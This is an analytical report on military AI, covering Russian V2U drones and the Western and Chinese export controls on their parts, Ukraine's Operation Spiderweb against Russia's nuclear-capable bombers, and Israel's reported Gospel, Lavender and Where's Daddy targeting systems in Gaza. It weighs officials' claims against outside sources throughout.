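Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and people close to them, who have an interest in tighter sanctions on Russia. The New York Times photographed the modules in two of the drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Russian state media have not disputed the general claim. In September 2026 RT repeated Beskrestnov's statement that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones, named the V2U and the new Molniya, and quoted experts who praised the achievement. RT is a propaganda outlet and gains from that boast, so its agreement is only modest support.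 Russia has probably used weapons that pick some of their own targets, but it is unproven that any particular V2U did so.

### Where the parts came from

UNITED24 Media reported that most of the V2U's components are Chinese, including its motor, GPS module, solid-state drive and rangefinder. A Russian company made the router with Chinese components. A light sensor came from Sony of Japan, and a relay came from the Irish company TE Connectivity. The Jetson Orin sits on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the HUR identified the board as the A203. CSIS and Long War Journal identify it as the A603.

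Across Russian drones generally, CSIS found that the parts most useful for AI are mainly American. It used a Ukrainian database of electronics recovered from Russian weapons and picked out 705 parts from drones that could support AI:

| Kind of part | Number recovered | Share from US-based companies | US parts, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | 265 |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | 84 |
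| Sensors | 118 | 38% | 45 |
| All | 705 | 56% | 394 |

Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the parts counted. The count treats every part alike, so a cheap processor that can barely run a small neural network counts as much as a Jetson Orin. It also includes only parts that Ukraine managed to recover and record. Still, it supports the conclusion that China supplies much of the V2U's body while American-designed chips do much of the computing.

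Direct exports from Western countries to Russia fell sharply after 2022, and CSIS found that China became the main route for restricted electronics into Russia. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons come through China. India was the second-largest route in 2024, when its firms, including some drug makers, shipped servers to Russia containing Nvidia chips worth $300 million. This was legal under Indian law because India had not joined the sanctions.

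Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in Zaporizhzhia were Nvidia products. It denied selling them in Russia but acknowledged that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one. A module costs several hundred dollars, about as much as an entire early Molniya drone, which reportedly cost $300.

### Sanctions and China's rules on parts

The Western restrictions began before anyone had seen a V2U. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion, the US Commerce Department required licences for a wide range of electronics, computers and sensors going to Russia, and said it would refuse most applications. Its stated aim was to cut Russia off from technology it needed to sustain its military. The European Union banned listed goods "which might contribute to Russia's military and technological enhancement". From 2023 the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan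 also kept a shared list of priority goods, with four types of integrated circuit, including processors and memory, at the top.

These rules restrict goods mostly by type. Customs codes do not distinguish a processor that recognises trucks from one that runs a radio, and the governments did not need that distinction because they wanted to deny Russia both. The rules are step three on the response scale, denial of parts. They are weak evidence of a red line on AI, because the governments would have cut off the same electronics if Russia had used them only in piloted drones and ordinary missiles.

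Chips kept reaching Russia long after export controls began in 2022. On 12 August 2026 the HUR reported that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin module with markings that dated it to March 2025, so Russia could not have bought the module before the war.

A small flow of modules past export controls could supply Russia's V2Us. As a rough calculation, if Russia launched 50 V2Us a day and paid $500 for each module, it would need about 18,000 modules a year, costing about $9 million. Customs services would have to find a few truckloads of goods that robot makers and laboratories buy legally all over the world. Calibre Defence notes that Western drone companies, including Helsing and Skydio, also use the Jetson family.

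China had more leverage over both armies because it makes so many of their drone motors and batteries. On 31 July 2023 its commerce ministry announced export controls on drones and drone parts, which took effect on 1 September. The controls covered certain engines, infrared cameras, radars, lasers and radio equipment, but not processors. Exporters needed licences for the controlled parts and could not ship any civilian drone they knew was meant for military use. The ministry presented the measure as a contribution to peace and said it was not aimed at any particular country.

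Ukraine disputes that China's export rules are neutral. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavic quadcopters to Ukraine while Russia could still buy them. Beijing replied that it supplied no lethal weapons to either side and strictly controlled goods with military uses. In October 2024 China had sanctioned Skydio, which supplies drones to Ukraine, cutting off its battery supply, but cited American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason.

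China could probably have made the V2U much harder to build, and CSIS reports that it has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons. But it is not known to have refused Russia anything because of what the V2U's software could do. Of the governments in this case, China therefore comes closest to tolerating the weapon.

### Why chips for training get different treatment

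The United States has separate controls on the chips that companies use to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The Commerce Department introduced these controls on 7 October 2022, chiefly to limit China, which it said used such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and improve its "autonomous military systems". Weapons like the V2U were therefore part of the stated reason for the controls, but the controls do not cover the kind of chip the V2U uses.

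The reason is the performance threshold. Since October 2023 the main test has been "total processing performance", roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Some data-centre chips need one at lower scores if they pack their computing power into a small area, but chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800.

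Nvidia advertises up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the most powerful Jetson Orin. Multiplying 275 by the 8-bit length gives a score of 2,200, less than half the threshold, and the cheaper versions score far lower. The H200, a data-centre chip, scores about 15,800. Seven of the strongest Jetsons would have nearly the same combined score as one H200, but training a large model also requires fast links between thousands of chips, which the Jetson lacks.

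| Controls | Declared purpose | How they select goods | Is a Jetson Orin covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU, on Russia, from 2022 | Weaken Russia's military and its industry | Mostly by type of product | Yes |
| China, on drones and parts, from 2023 | Keep civilian drones out of military use | By type of part | No |
| US, on advanced chips for China, from 2022 | Limit China's military use of advanced computing and AI | By computing performance | No, for most buyers |

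One explanation for the gap is that the United States bases its controls on general capability. It requires licences for the chips that could train a frontier model, but lets China, its main military rival, buy the module that Russia puts in its most autonomous drones. The other explanation is that small chips are too cheap and common to control, so Washington set a threshold it had some chance of enforcing.

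The second explanation has considerable merit in Russia's case. The Jetson is already banned there, but Russia gets it anyway. According to Molfar's study, visual navigation now needs only a credit-card-sized computer such as the Raspberry Pi 4, and the last step from recognising a target to attacking it unaided no longer depends on better hardware. If the United States stopped Russia from getting the Jetson, Russia could probably use weaker chips and accept more mistakes.

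The difficulty of enforcement explains less about China, because it would be fairly easy to require licences for direct sales of Jetsons to Chinese buyers, even if smuggling continued. Frontier chips have also been hard to police. Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024 and is reportedly under investigation for diverting chips to China, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Washington responded to such leaks by adding controls. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that in November 2026 it closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely.

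The rule on remote access is the best evidence for a line drawn at general capability. A drone under jamming cannot rely on a distant server, so CSIS treats onboard computing as a necessity for these weapons. Restricting remote access to chips in a foreign data centre therefore does nothing about the V2U, and makes sense only if the concern is large amounts of computing, wherever the chips are.

The United States also allows some sales above the threshold in return for money. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, although the chip scores more than three times the threshold. Before the Commerce Department licensed their export, the chips had to pass through the United States for a security review, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them. Senior Democrats criticized the arrangement in a letter on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) website,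 saying that the department had approved buyers with ties to China's government and military. A state that saw the H200 as a threat to its survival would be unlikely to allow the sale for a quarter of the price. The controls are still a deterrent response, because their purpose is to limit what China can do with AI, but they are much milder than the sabotage that MAIM predicts.

US export controls may soon cover less powerful chips. After the Zaporizhzhia deaths became public in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for congressional action and asked Nvidia's chief executive to testify, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). By the end of November, US officials were considering tighter export rules for the Jetson family but had not decided which models to include, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls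 on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026). Their motive is unclear, because Washington was by then in a wider dispute over chips reaching China. If the rule were meant to address autonomous drones, and not just to slow China's robot makers, it would be the first denial of parts in this case aimed at the AI inside the weapon.

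## The June 2025 drone strike on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers

On 1 June 2025, in an operation Ukraine called Spider's Web, or Spiderweb, its security service, the SBU, used small quadcopters to destroy bombers that Russia counts among its nuclear forces. The Hornet and the V2U, by contrast, threaten troops, vehicles and supply lines. Of all the attacks with cheap drones, this was the most likely to push a great power to do more than protest.

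### Trucks, cabins and 117 drones

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) set up a haulage company in Chelyabinsk, a Russian city near the border with Kazakhstan, and rented premises close to the office of the FSB, Russia's security service. The company bought five trucks and hired Russian drivers. In the SBU's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said the cargo was 150 drones hidden in wooden cabins, with batteries and solar panels to keep them charged in temperatures as low as minus 40. Each drone carried two 800-gram charges designed to burn through an aircraft's fuselage and explode inside.

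The drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near the air bases at their assigned times. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the number launched at 117. The drones attacked Belaya in Siberia (more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine), Olenya in the Arctic, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in central Russia. A fifth truck, bound for the Ukrainka base in the Far East, caught fire and exploded.

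Starchak (2025) explains in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have a runway long enough for heavy bombers. After Ukraine repeatedly struck the bombers' base at Engels, Russian commanders moved some of them to Belaya and Olenya, where they stood in the open.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web' hitting 41 russian strategic aircraft* reports that the agency hit 41 aircraft and damaged most of them beyond repair. Maliuk later said 41 were destroyed. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports American officials as saying that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10.

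Satellite images support the lower figure for aircraft destroyed. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts seven Tu-95s, heavy bombers that launch cruise missiles, and four shorter-range Tu-22M3s. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) adds a cargo plane and finds no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any Tu-160, Russia's other heavy bomber. The number damaged is less certain, because satellite images can easily miss a hole in a wing. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia would restore the aircraft and insisted that the drones had destroyed nothing, which the images contradict (Reuters, 2025).

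Even by the lower count, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones it launched, and CSIS puts their cost at $600 to $1,000 per drone. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3. At its current rate of one new strategic bomber a year, it would need at least seven years to replace the seven Tu-95s.

### What the AI did

The SBU made a fairly limited claim about AI. It described a mix of manual control and AI algorithms, and said some drones lost their signal and switched to "performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", in the translation that Janes quotes. The warhead then went off automatically when the drone touched its target.

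Nothing in that description requires AI that recognises objects. The drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot popular with hobbyists, which can follow a stored list of waypoints and keep a drone steady while it waits for commands. Russia's mobile phone network connected them to pilots in Ukraine. *We have the technology!*, Swedish master sergeant Winberg's study of the videos, concludes that some drones flew more than six kilometres by themselves with the help of GPS, then hovered until a pilot took over and steered them on to a wing or fuselage. A drone that lost contact with its pilot could have flown to a spot where a bomber usually parked and blown up there. An ordinary contact fuse would explain the automatic detonation.

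A more dramatic story spread on the first day. Clash Report, an account on X, wrote without giving a source that Ukraine had trained targeting algorithms on old Soviet bombers at a museum in Poltava. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* credited Clash Report and described every drone as AI-guided, including those that never took off. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) later repeated the museum story, attributing it to "reports".

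CSIS thinks the museum aircraft probably supplied training data for software that helped pilots hit weak points, though it acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed any AI-assisted autonomous strike. Its main evidence is that the drones hit the places SBU planners had marked on pictures of the aircraft. This is weak evidence, because a skilled pilot with the same pictures would aim at the same places, and Maliuk said the agency's best drone operators carried out the attack.

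The only confirmed use of what the SBU called AI is therefore navigation by autopilot. If recognition software did help with the last few metres, it provided terminal guidance towards an aircraft a pilot had picked. Spiderweb would have involved autonomous weapons only if a drone without a link to a pilot had searched for a bomber and chosen one, and no published evidence shows that. The strike is therefore a much better test of how Russia reacts to an attack on its nuclear forces than of how it reacts to AI.

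### The clause in Russia's nuclear doctrine

Vladimir Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine in November 2024. Point 19(c) lists, as a condition for possible nuclear use, an adversary's actions against critically important state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, 2024). An American translation, the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), has "a strike" instead of "actions", and "actions" might also cover hacking or sabotage. A drone attack on an air base fits either version.

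One reason to think Ukraine met the condition is that the doctrine's definition of Russia's nuclear forces includes air-based forces. Ukraine destroyed seven of perhaps 52 Tu-95s, or 13 percent, and might have destroyed more if the truck bound for Ukrainka had arrived. The day after the strike, a commentator on the Russian website Pravda.ru argued that, under the doctrine, such attacks could justify using nuclear weapons.

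The case against depends on the words "would disrupt". Kristensen and colleagues count about 1,796 deployed Russian strategic warheads. Only about 200 of these are at bomber bases, and the bombers do not normally carry them. The other 1,596 are on missiles in silos, trucks and submarines, which Spiderweb did not attack. Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack was therefore almost the same on 2 June as on 31 May.

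The other four conditions fit less well:

| Condition for possible nuclear use | Did Spiderweb meet it? |
|---|---|
| 19(a) Reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or an ally | No |
| 19(b) Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | No |
| 19(c) Actions that would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Arguably |
| 19(d) Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Hardly, since the damage was confined to a few airfields |
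| 19(e) A mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border | No, because the drones took off inside Russia |

The last row matters because the Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center's *The Kremlin's Nuclear Rhetoric Failed* quotes 19(e) when describing the threat that Ukraine defied. The SBU had brought the drones over the border as cargo, so on a literal reading the condition in 19(e) never applied.

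Russia's nuclear doctrine describes circumstances that make nuclear use possible and leaves the decision to the president, so the strike would not have obliged Russia to act even if it had met one of those conditions. The doctrine also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of a response among its principles.

### How Russia responded

Russia's Defence Ministry acknowledged the attack the same day. According to DW, the ministry said that drones launched close to airfields had set several aircraft on fire in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, and that Russia had repelled most of the attacks. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul on 2 June for talks, as planned.

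The threats came on 4 June, when Ryabkov said that all options were on the table and that the choice was up to the military. Moscow also accused the West of involvement and asked the United States and Britain to restrain Kyiv, according to Reuters' *Russia urges US and UK to restrain Ukraine after attacks on bombers* (2025). The accusation was serious because point 11 of Russia's nuclear doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Washington and London said they had not known about the operation in advance.

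Putin and Donald Trump spoke by telephone that evening for a little over an hour. Trump said afterwards that Putin had told him "very strongly" that he would have to respond to the attack on the airfields, RFE/RL reported. The Kremlin's *Comment by Aide to the President Yury Ushakov* (2025) covers the airfields in only two sentences, one of which reports Trump's assurance that the Americans had received no warning. Ushakov used the word terrorism for attacks on civilians, by which he meant the suspected sabotage of railway bridges, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump warns Putin will seek revenge for Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025). The next day Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would respond "how and when our military deems it appropriate", according to the Irish Examiner's *Russia warns it will respond to Ukraine drone attacks* (2025).

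Russian missiles and drones hit cities across Ukraine on the night of 5 June. Ukrainian reports said that Tu-160s launched 36 cruise missiles in place of the lost Tu-95s. How much of this was retaliation is unclear. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* notes that Russia had sent 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, its largest wave until then, and more than 1,000 drones and missiles over several days the previous weekend. Russia would probably have bombed Ukraine that week even without Spiderweb.

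Russia's most lasting known reaction was to move the bombers. Kristensen and colleagues report that most Tu-95s now appear at Ukrainka, with only one or two at each of the other bases, and that Tu-160s have stopped deploying to Belaya. There was no nuclear response. The New START treaty, which capped Russian and American strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Russia indicated it would keep to the limits for the time being.

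No Russian official is known to have named AI as the grievance, even though the SBU was advertising its AI on 4 June, the day Ryabkov issued his threat and Putin spoke to Trump. The Defence Ministry's statement identified the drones by type and by where they took off. Ryabkov complained that Ukraine had attacked deep inside Russia with Western help. None of Russia's reactions was a deterrent response to AI. On the response scale, the complaints and the appeal to London and Washington belong to steps one and two, and the bombing was part of a war already under way.

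### Bluff, threshold or target

The lack of a nuclear response may mean that Russia's declared red line was a bluff. Ukraine attacked bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia replied with the same kind of air raid as before. Earlier strikes partly support this reading. Drones had already damaged a Tu-95 at Engels in December 2022 and destroyed a Tu-22M3 at Soltsy in August 2023, so Kyiv had good reason to think it could go further. Starchak adds that Russian planners delayed building shelters partly because they assumed that fear of a nuclear response would protect the bombers.

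The view that Russia was bluffing assumes that Ukraine clearly crossed the line in paragraph 19(c) of Russia's nuclear doctrine, but the text leaves that open. Starchak suggests instead that the threat is real but aimed at the United States. In this interpretation, the doctrine is meant to prevent a global war and does not cover strikes in a local conventional one. Western governments would be unwise to conclude from Spiderweb that they could safely bomb the same airfields.

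A better-supported explanation is that the damage fell below Russia's real threshold. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* points out that bombers are slow, easy to shoot down and vulnerable on the ground, so Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles for retaliation. Destroying a missile submarine in dock would be far more dangerous. Starchak argues that years of launching conventional missiles at Syria and Ukraine have turned the bombers into conventional weapons in practice. Russia's government took a similar position on 11 June, when Ryabkov said the strikes had not significantly affected nuclear deterrence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's nuclear deterrent against US not 'significantly' affected by Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*.

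Ryabkov is an unreliable source on the damage and had an obvious motive to play it down. His statement is still relevant to the red line because it amounts to a public denial that 19(c) applied. A government preparing to invoke the clause would have said that it applied.

The threshold and bluff explanations predict the same Russian response to an attack on bombers and differ only for more serious attacks. If Ukraine sank a ballistic missile submarine and Russia again did nothing unusual, the bluff explanation would become much more plausible.

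The remaining explanation is that Russia's red line concerns the targets and effects of an attack, whatever technology the attacker uses. The doctrine is consistent with this, since point 19(c) specifies a kind of site and a consequence. The doctrine also lists drones among the military risks Russia wants to deter, alongside cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and lasers, but it never mentions AI or autonomy. Russian officials' complaints followed the same pattern.

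Spiderweb alone cannot establish this, because AI played so small a part that Moscow had hardly any use of it to object to. The closest comparison is with the earlier attacks on Engels, which nobody credited to AI. Russia reacted to those in much the same way, by complaining, moving aircraft and discussing shelters it did not build. The comparison is rough because Spiderweb did far more damage, but the SBU's talk of AI made no visible difference to Russia's reaction.

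Russia's red line probably depends on both the kind of target and the amount of damage. The threshold for a response to AI would then be higher than the phrase "nuclear forces" suggests, because drones destroyed part of those forces without triggering a response. Only an AI system that threatened Russia's submarines or mobile missiles, which would be closer to the "strategic monopoly" described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would test whether Russia would act.

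## Reported AI targeting systems in Gaza: the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

In Gaza, much of the criticism has concerned how Israel's army chose its targets. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that software drew up lists of buildings to bomb and people to kill, and that officers approved many of the names with barely any review. The army denies this. The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Gaza's health authorities have since counted more than 73,000 Palestinian deaths (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*).

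These systems depended on decades of surveillance of one small territory whose militants had almost no air defences, so they did not threaten any great power. The Gaza case therefore tests whether any state would act against the use of AI to choose human targets when its own security was not at stake.

### What each system reportedly does

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets. The first investigation of it, by the online magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, described software that could generate targets almost automatically (excerpted in Longreads, 2023). Its workings are secret, but Elliott, a war crimes researcher, plausibly guesses in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article for the law blog Opinio Juris, that the software suggests an address to an analyst when satellite images, phone data and informants' reports repeatedly link a militant to it. Elliott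 expects that this would often be the militant's family home.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the journalist Yuval Abraham published on 3 April, again with Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war told Abraham that the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it then looked for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

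Some of the evidence comes from sources other than those six officers. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a commander introduced as Colonel Yoav described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He led the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit. He said the system had helped find the commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and that people made the final decisions.

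Where's Daddy tracks people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them goes home. According to +972 Magazine, it was one of several such programs. Human Rights Watch (2024) also described a tool that used mobile phone data to monitor whether residents had left areas the army had told them to evacuate.

All three are targeting-support systems and not autonomous weapons, although CSIS's proposed change to the Pentagon's definition would bring them closer to qualifying.

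### From a phone record to an air strike

A 2021 book on AI and war lists three warning signs that someone may be a militant: changing phones every few months, moving house often and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. According to +972 Magazine, the book's author was the commander of Unit 8200. The list of signs Lavender actually uses is secret, and nobody has published a real target's file.

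Lavender combines such signs into a rating, and people decide how high a rating makes someone a potential target. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, because they were under constant pressure to find more.

If the man's rating is high enough, an officer reviews the nomination. The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only required check was that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. An officer could check this by listening to the target's voice on the phone.

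An officer then adds the man to Where's Daddy, which alerts a targeting officer when the man enters his house. The targeting officer marks the house for bombing. Fairly low-ranking officers could add people to the system, and one said he had added about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

The next step was to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. Software calculated the number of civilians in each house, though the officers said its counts were inaccurate, and the strike could go ahead if the number was within the current limit. One officer said the limit for a junior militant was 20 civilians, and another said it was 15. B. recalled that it began at 15, dropped to five after a week, and then rose again. When the limit was five, B. said, they could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

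Officers usually chose unguided bombs to strike junior militants because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. Sometimes a bomb destroyed a house after the targeted man had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there.

People set the threshold, confirmed that the target was male, put him on the tracking list and approved the bombing of the house. But according to the officers, nobody had to check whether he was a militant. The army says its analysts always had to check this, and that is the most important factual dispute about Lavender.

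### What the officers' figures add up to

The figures that other journalists repeated most often do not all rest on the same number of witnesses.

| Figure | Basis in the 2024 article |
|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four officers; B. called it the system's peak |
| About 10 percent marked wrongly | An internal check of a random sample of several hundred people |
| About 20 seconds per review | B., describing the check on junior targets |
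| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers |
| More than 100 allowed for a senior commander | Officers describing several particular strikes |

A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer would need about 206 hours to get through the whole list, and ten reviewers could finish in about 21 hours. Spending half an hour on each person would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for 50 analysts, which was slow but feasible for an army willing to wait.

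The estimate of 3,700 mistakes is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would put the number anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The army reportedly took the sample about two weeks into the war, while the list reached 37,000 only when officers defined a Hamas operative broadly. The names added under that broad definition were probably wrong more often.

This problem is worse because militants are a small share of Gaza's population. If 33,300 of the 37,000 were correct, the 3,700 mistakes would mean Lavender had wrongly marked about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. If a lower threshold doubled that rate to one in 300 and found no more militants, there would be 7,400 mistakes, and their share of the list would rise from 10 to 18 percent. A small change in how often the software wrongly marks residents can therefore greatly change how far an officer should trust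 a name on the list.

It is also unclear what the army counted as a correct answer. The article says the army checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing. One officer said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Even a correct identification would not settle whether an attack was legal. According to an analysis by West Point's Lieber Institute, such systems can identify a person but cannot assess whether the law protects that person, for example as a fighter who is out of combat.

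Another kind of error occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person's house. B. said these cases accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. The male-only check would miss them whenever the phone's new owner was a man.

These figures don't show how many people on the list the army attacked. Killing all 37,000, and 15 civilians with each of them, would have caused more than 590,000 deaths, about eight times the toll Gaza's health authorities have reported for the whole war. Either the army never attacked most of the people on the list, or most strikes killed far fewer civilians than the limit allowed, and probably both are true.

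The officers also disagreed about the timing. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one officer said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, much of that bombing took place before the approval that the article treats as decisive.

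### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own stricter rules.

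In its reply, the army also said that commanders weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, and that it does not attack if the harm would be excessive. It said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that other developed armies also use unguided bombs. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a separate statement to +972 Magazine, it described its software as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", the army's term for establishing that someone is a legitimate target.

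The dispute revived in September 2026, when the film *NAZA* opened at the Venice Film Festival. Its title is the army's shorthand for expected civilian deaths. The IDF responded that only people select and approve strikes. On 1 October it published a seven-point rebuttal, which Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, set out:

1. Its directives distinguish between militants and civilians, and prohibit intentional attacks on civilians.
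2. It never planned or carried out a strike that it expected to kill 500 civilians or close to that number, as people in the film claimed.
3. AI has never independently selected targets. Authorised intelligence officers identify them, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to attack.
4. Its directives never gave automatic approval for a fixed number of civilian deaths, such as 20 for a junior militant.
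5. Lavender is a database that assists intelligence analysts, and it does not contain targets approved for attack.
6. An evacuation warning does not permit attacks that disregard the civilians who stay behind.
7. It assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

The third point, that AI has never *independently* selected a target, is narrower than the 2024 denial that the army uses AI to predict who is a terrorist. A system that ranks residents and hands the highest-rated names to an analyst would contradict only the 2024 denial. Colonel Yoav's lecture is hard to reconcile with that denial but easy to reconcile with the later statement.

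The army also said that nobody could verify the identities of the anonymous interviewees, and that intelligence staff usually see only the early stages of a process that operational units complete. The second point is a reasonable objection to what the officers said about final approval, but it does less to discredit their account of the 20-second check, which took place at the stage where they worked.

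### Two attempts to reconcile the accounts

Elliott argues that the army and the officers could both be telling the truth, because the army describes how its tools and procedures were meant to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure after 7 October. Recommendations intended for further analysis then became targets that commanders approved without much thought. The fourth point of the army's rebuttal fits this explanation, since it covers what "binding directives" allowed but not whether officers followed them.

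Elliott's main evidence is the speed of the bombing. Israel's air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. From an estimate that at most 50 lawyers served the command running the war, he guesses that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any moment. He doubts that they could have reviewed so many targets carefully.

His own numbers are less damning than they seem, because ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour could have spent nearly 17 minutes on each target if they did nothing else. Those 100 hours also ended before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, so the numbers are evidence of haste but provide little evidence about that system.

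Cox, a former American military lawyer, challenged the article in its comments. Cox wrote that armies need not have a lawyer review every target, that intelligence and operations staff work better together than apart, and that readers should distrust accounts from unnamed sources. On this view, an army might adopt such software because it cares about the law and wants to reduce mistakes. Elliott replied that no Israeli troops were fighting inside Gaza on 8 October, so few of the early strikes were urgent enough to justify shortcuts.

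Noah Sylvia's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, is more cautious about the facts. Sylvia writes that outsiders cannot establish what the systems do unless the army gives them full access. He adds that the large number of targets makes it more likely that analysts did not examine each one thoroughly.

Sylvia explains how the same software could save civilian lives or lead to more civilian deaths. A machine that sifts phone records and images could give an analyst more evidence about each person than a team could collect by hand. But analysts need to know why the software flagged someone, and they need other evidence to confirm the suspicion. A high threshold for targeting someone reduces mistakes, while a low one can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. He concludes that Israel used AI to enlarge and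 speed up its targeting, and that the people who made those choices are responsible for failures.

He also found no sign that the army was using the results of its strikes to correct its models. In 2026 the army said it had reviewed hundreds of incidents, which answers part of this criticism, but it did not say whether the reviews led to any software changes.

### What later reporting confirmed

The best-confirmed part of the reporting is how many civilian deaths the army would accept. According to Country News, The New York Times published an investigation in December 2024 based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to choose or vet targets. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a summary by Airwars, a London-based group that monitors air strikes, says that within hours of the Hamas attack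 the army began to allow strikes on relatively low-level Hamas members that endangered up to 20 civilians each. Airwars itself documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

The limits were much lower in previous wars with Hamas. The air force could usually strike only if it expected no civilian deaths, though officers sometimes accepted a risk of up to five or, rarely, ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on the same investigation. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods remained lawful.

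The New York Times investigation also suggests why the army wanted the software. According to Common Dreams, the air force quickly used up a list of hundreds of carefully vetted militants and military sites, then pressed for thousands of new targets. B. had given a similar reason for Lavender, saying the army did not know who the junior militants were because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

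These findings support the officers' account of the rules, but they do not show that Lavender's list was accurate or that reviews took 20 seconds. A limit of 20 civilians is also compatible with the army's statement that it never gave automatic approval, if officers still had to decide on each strike.

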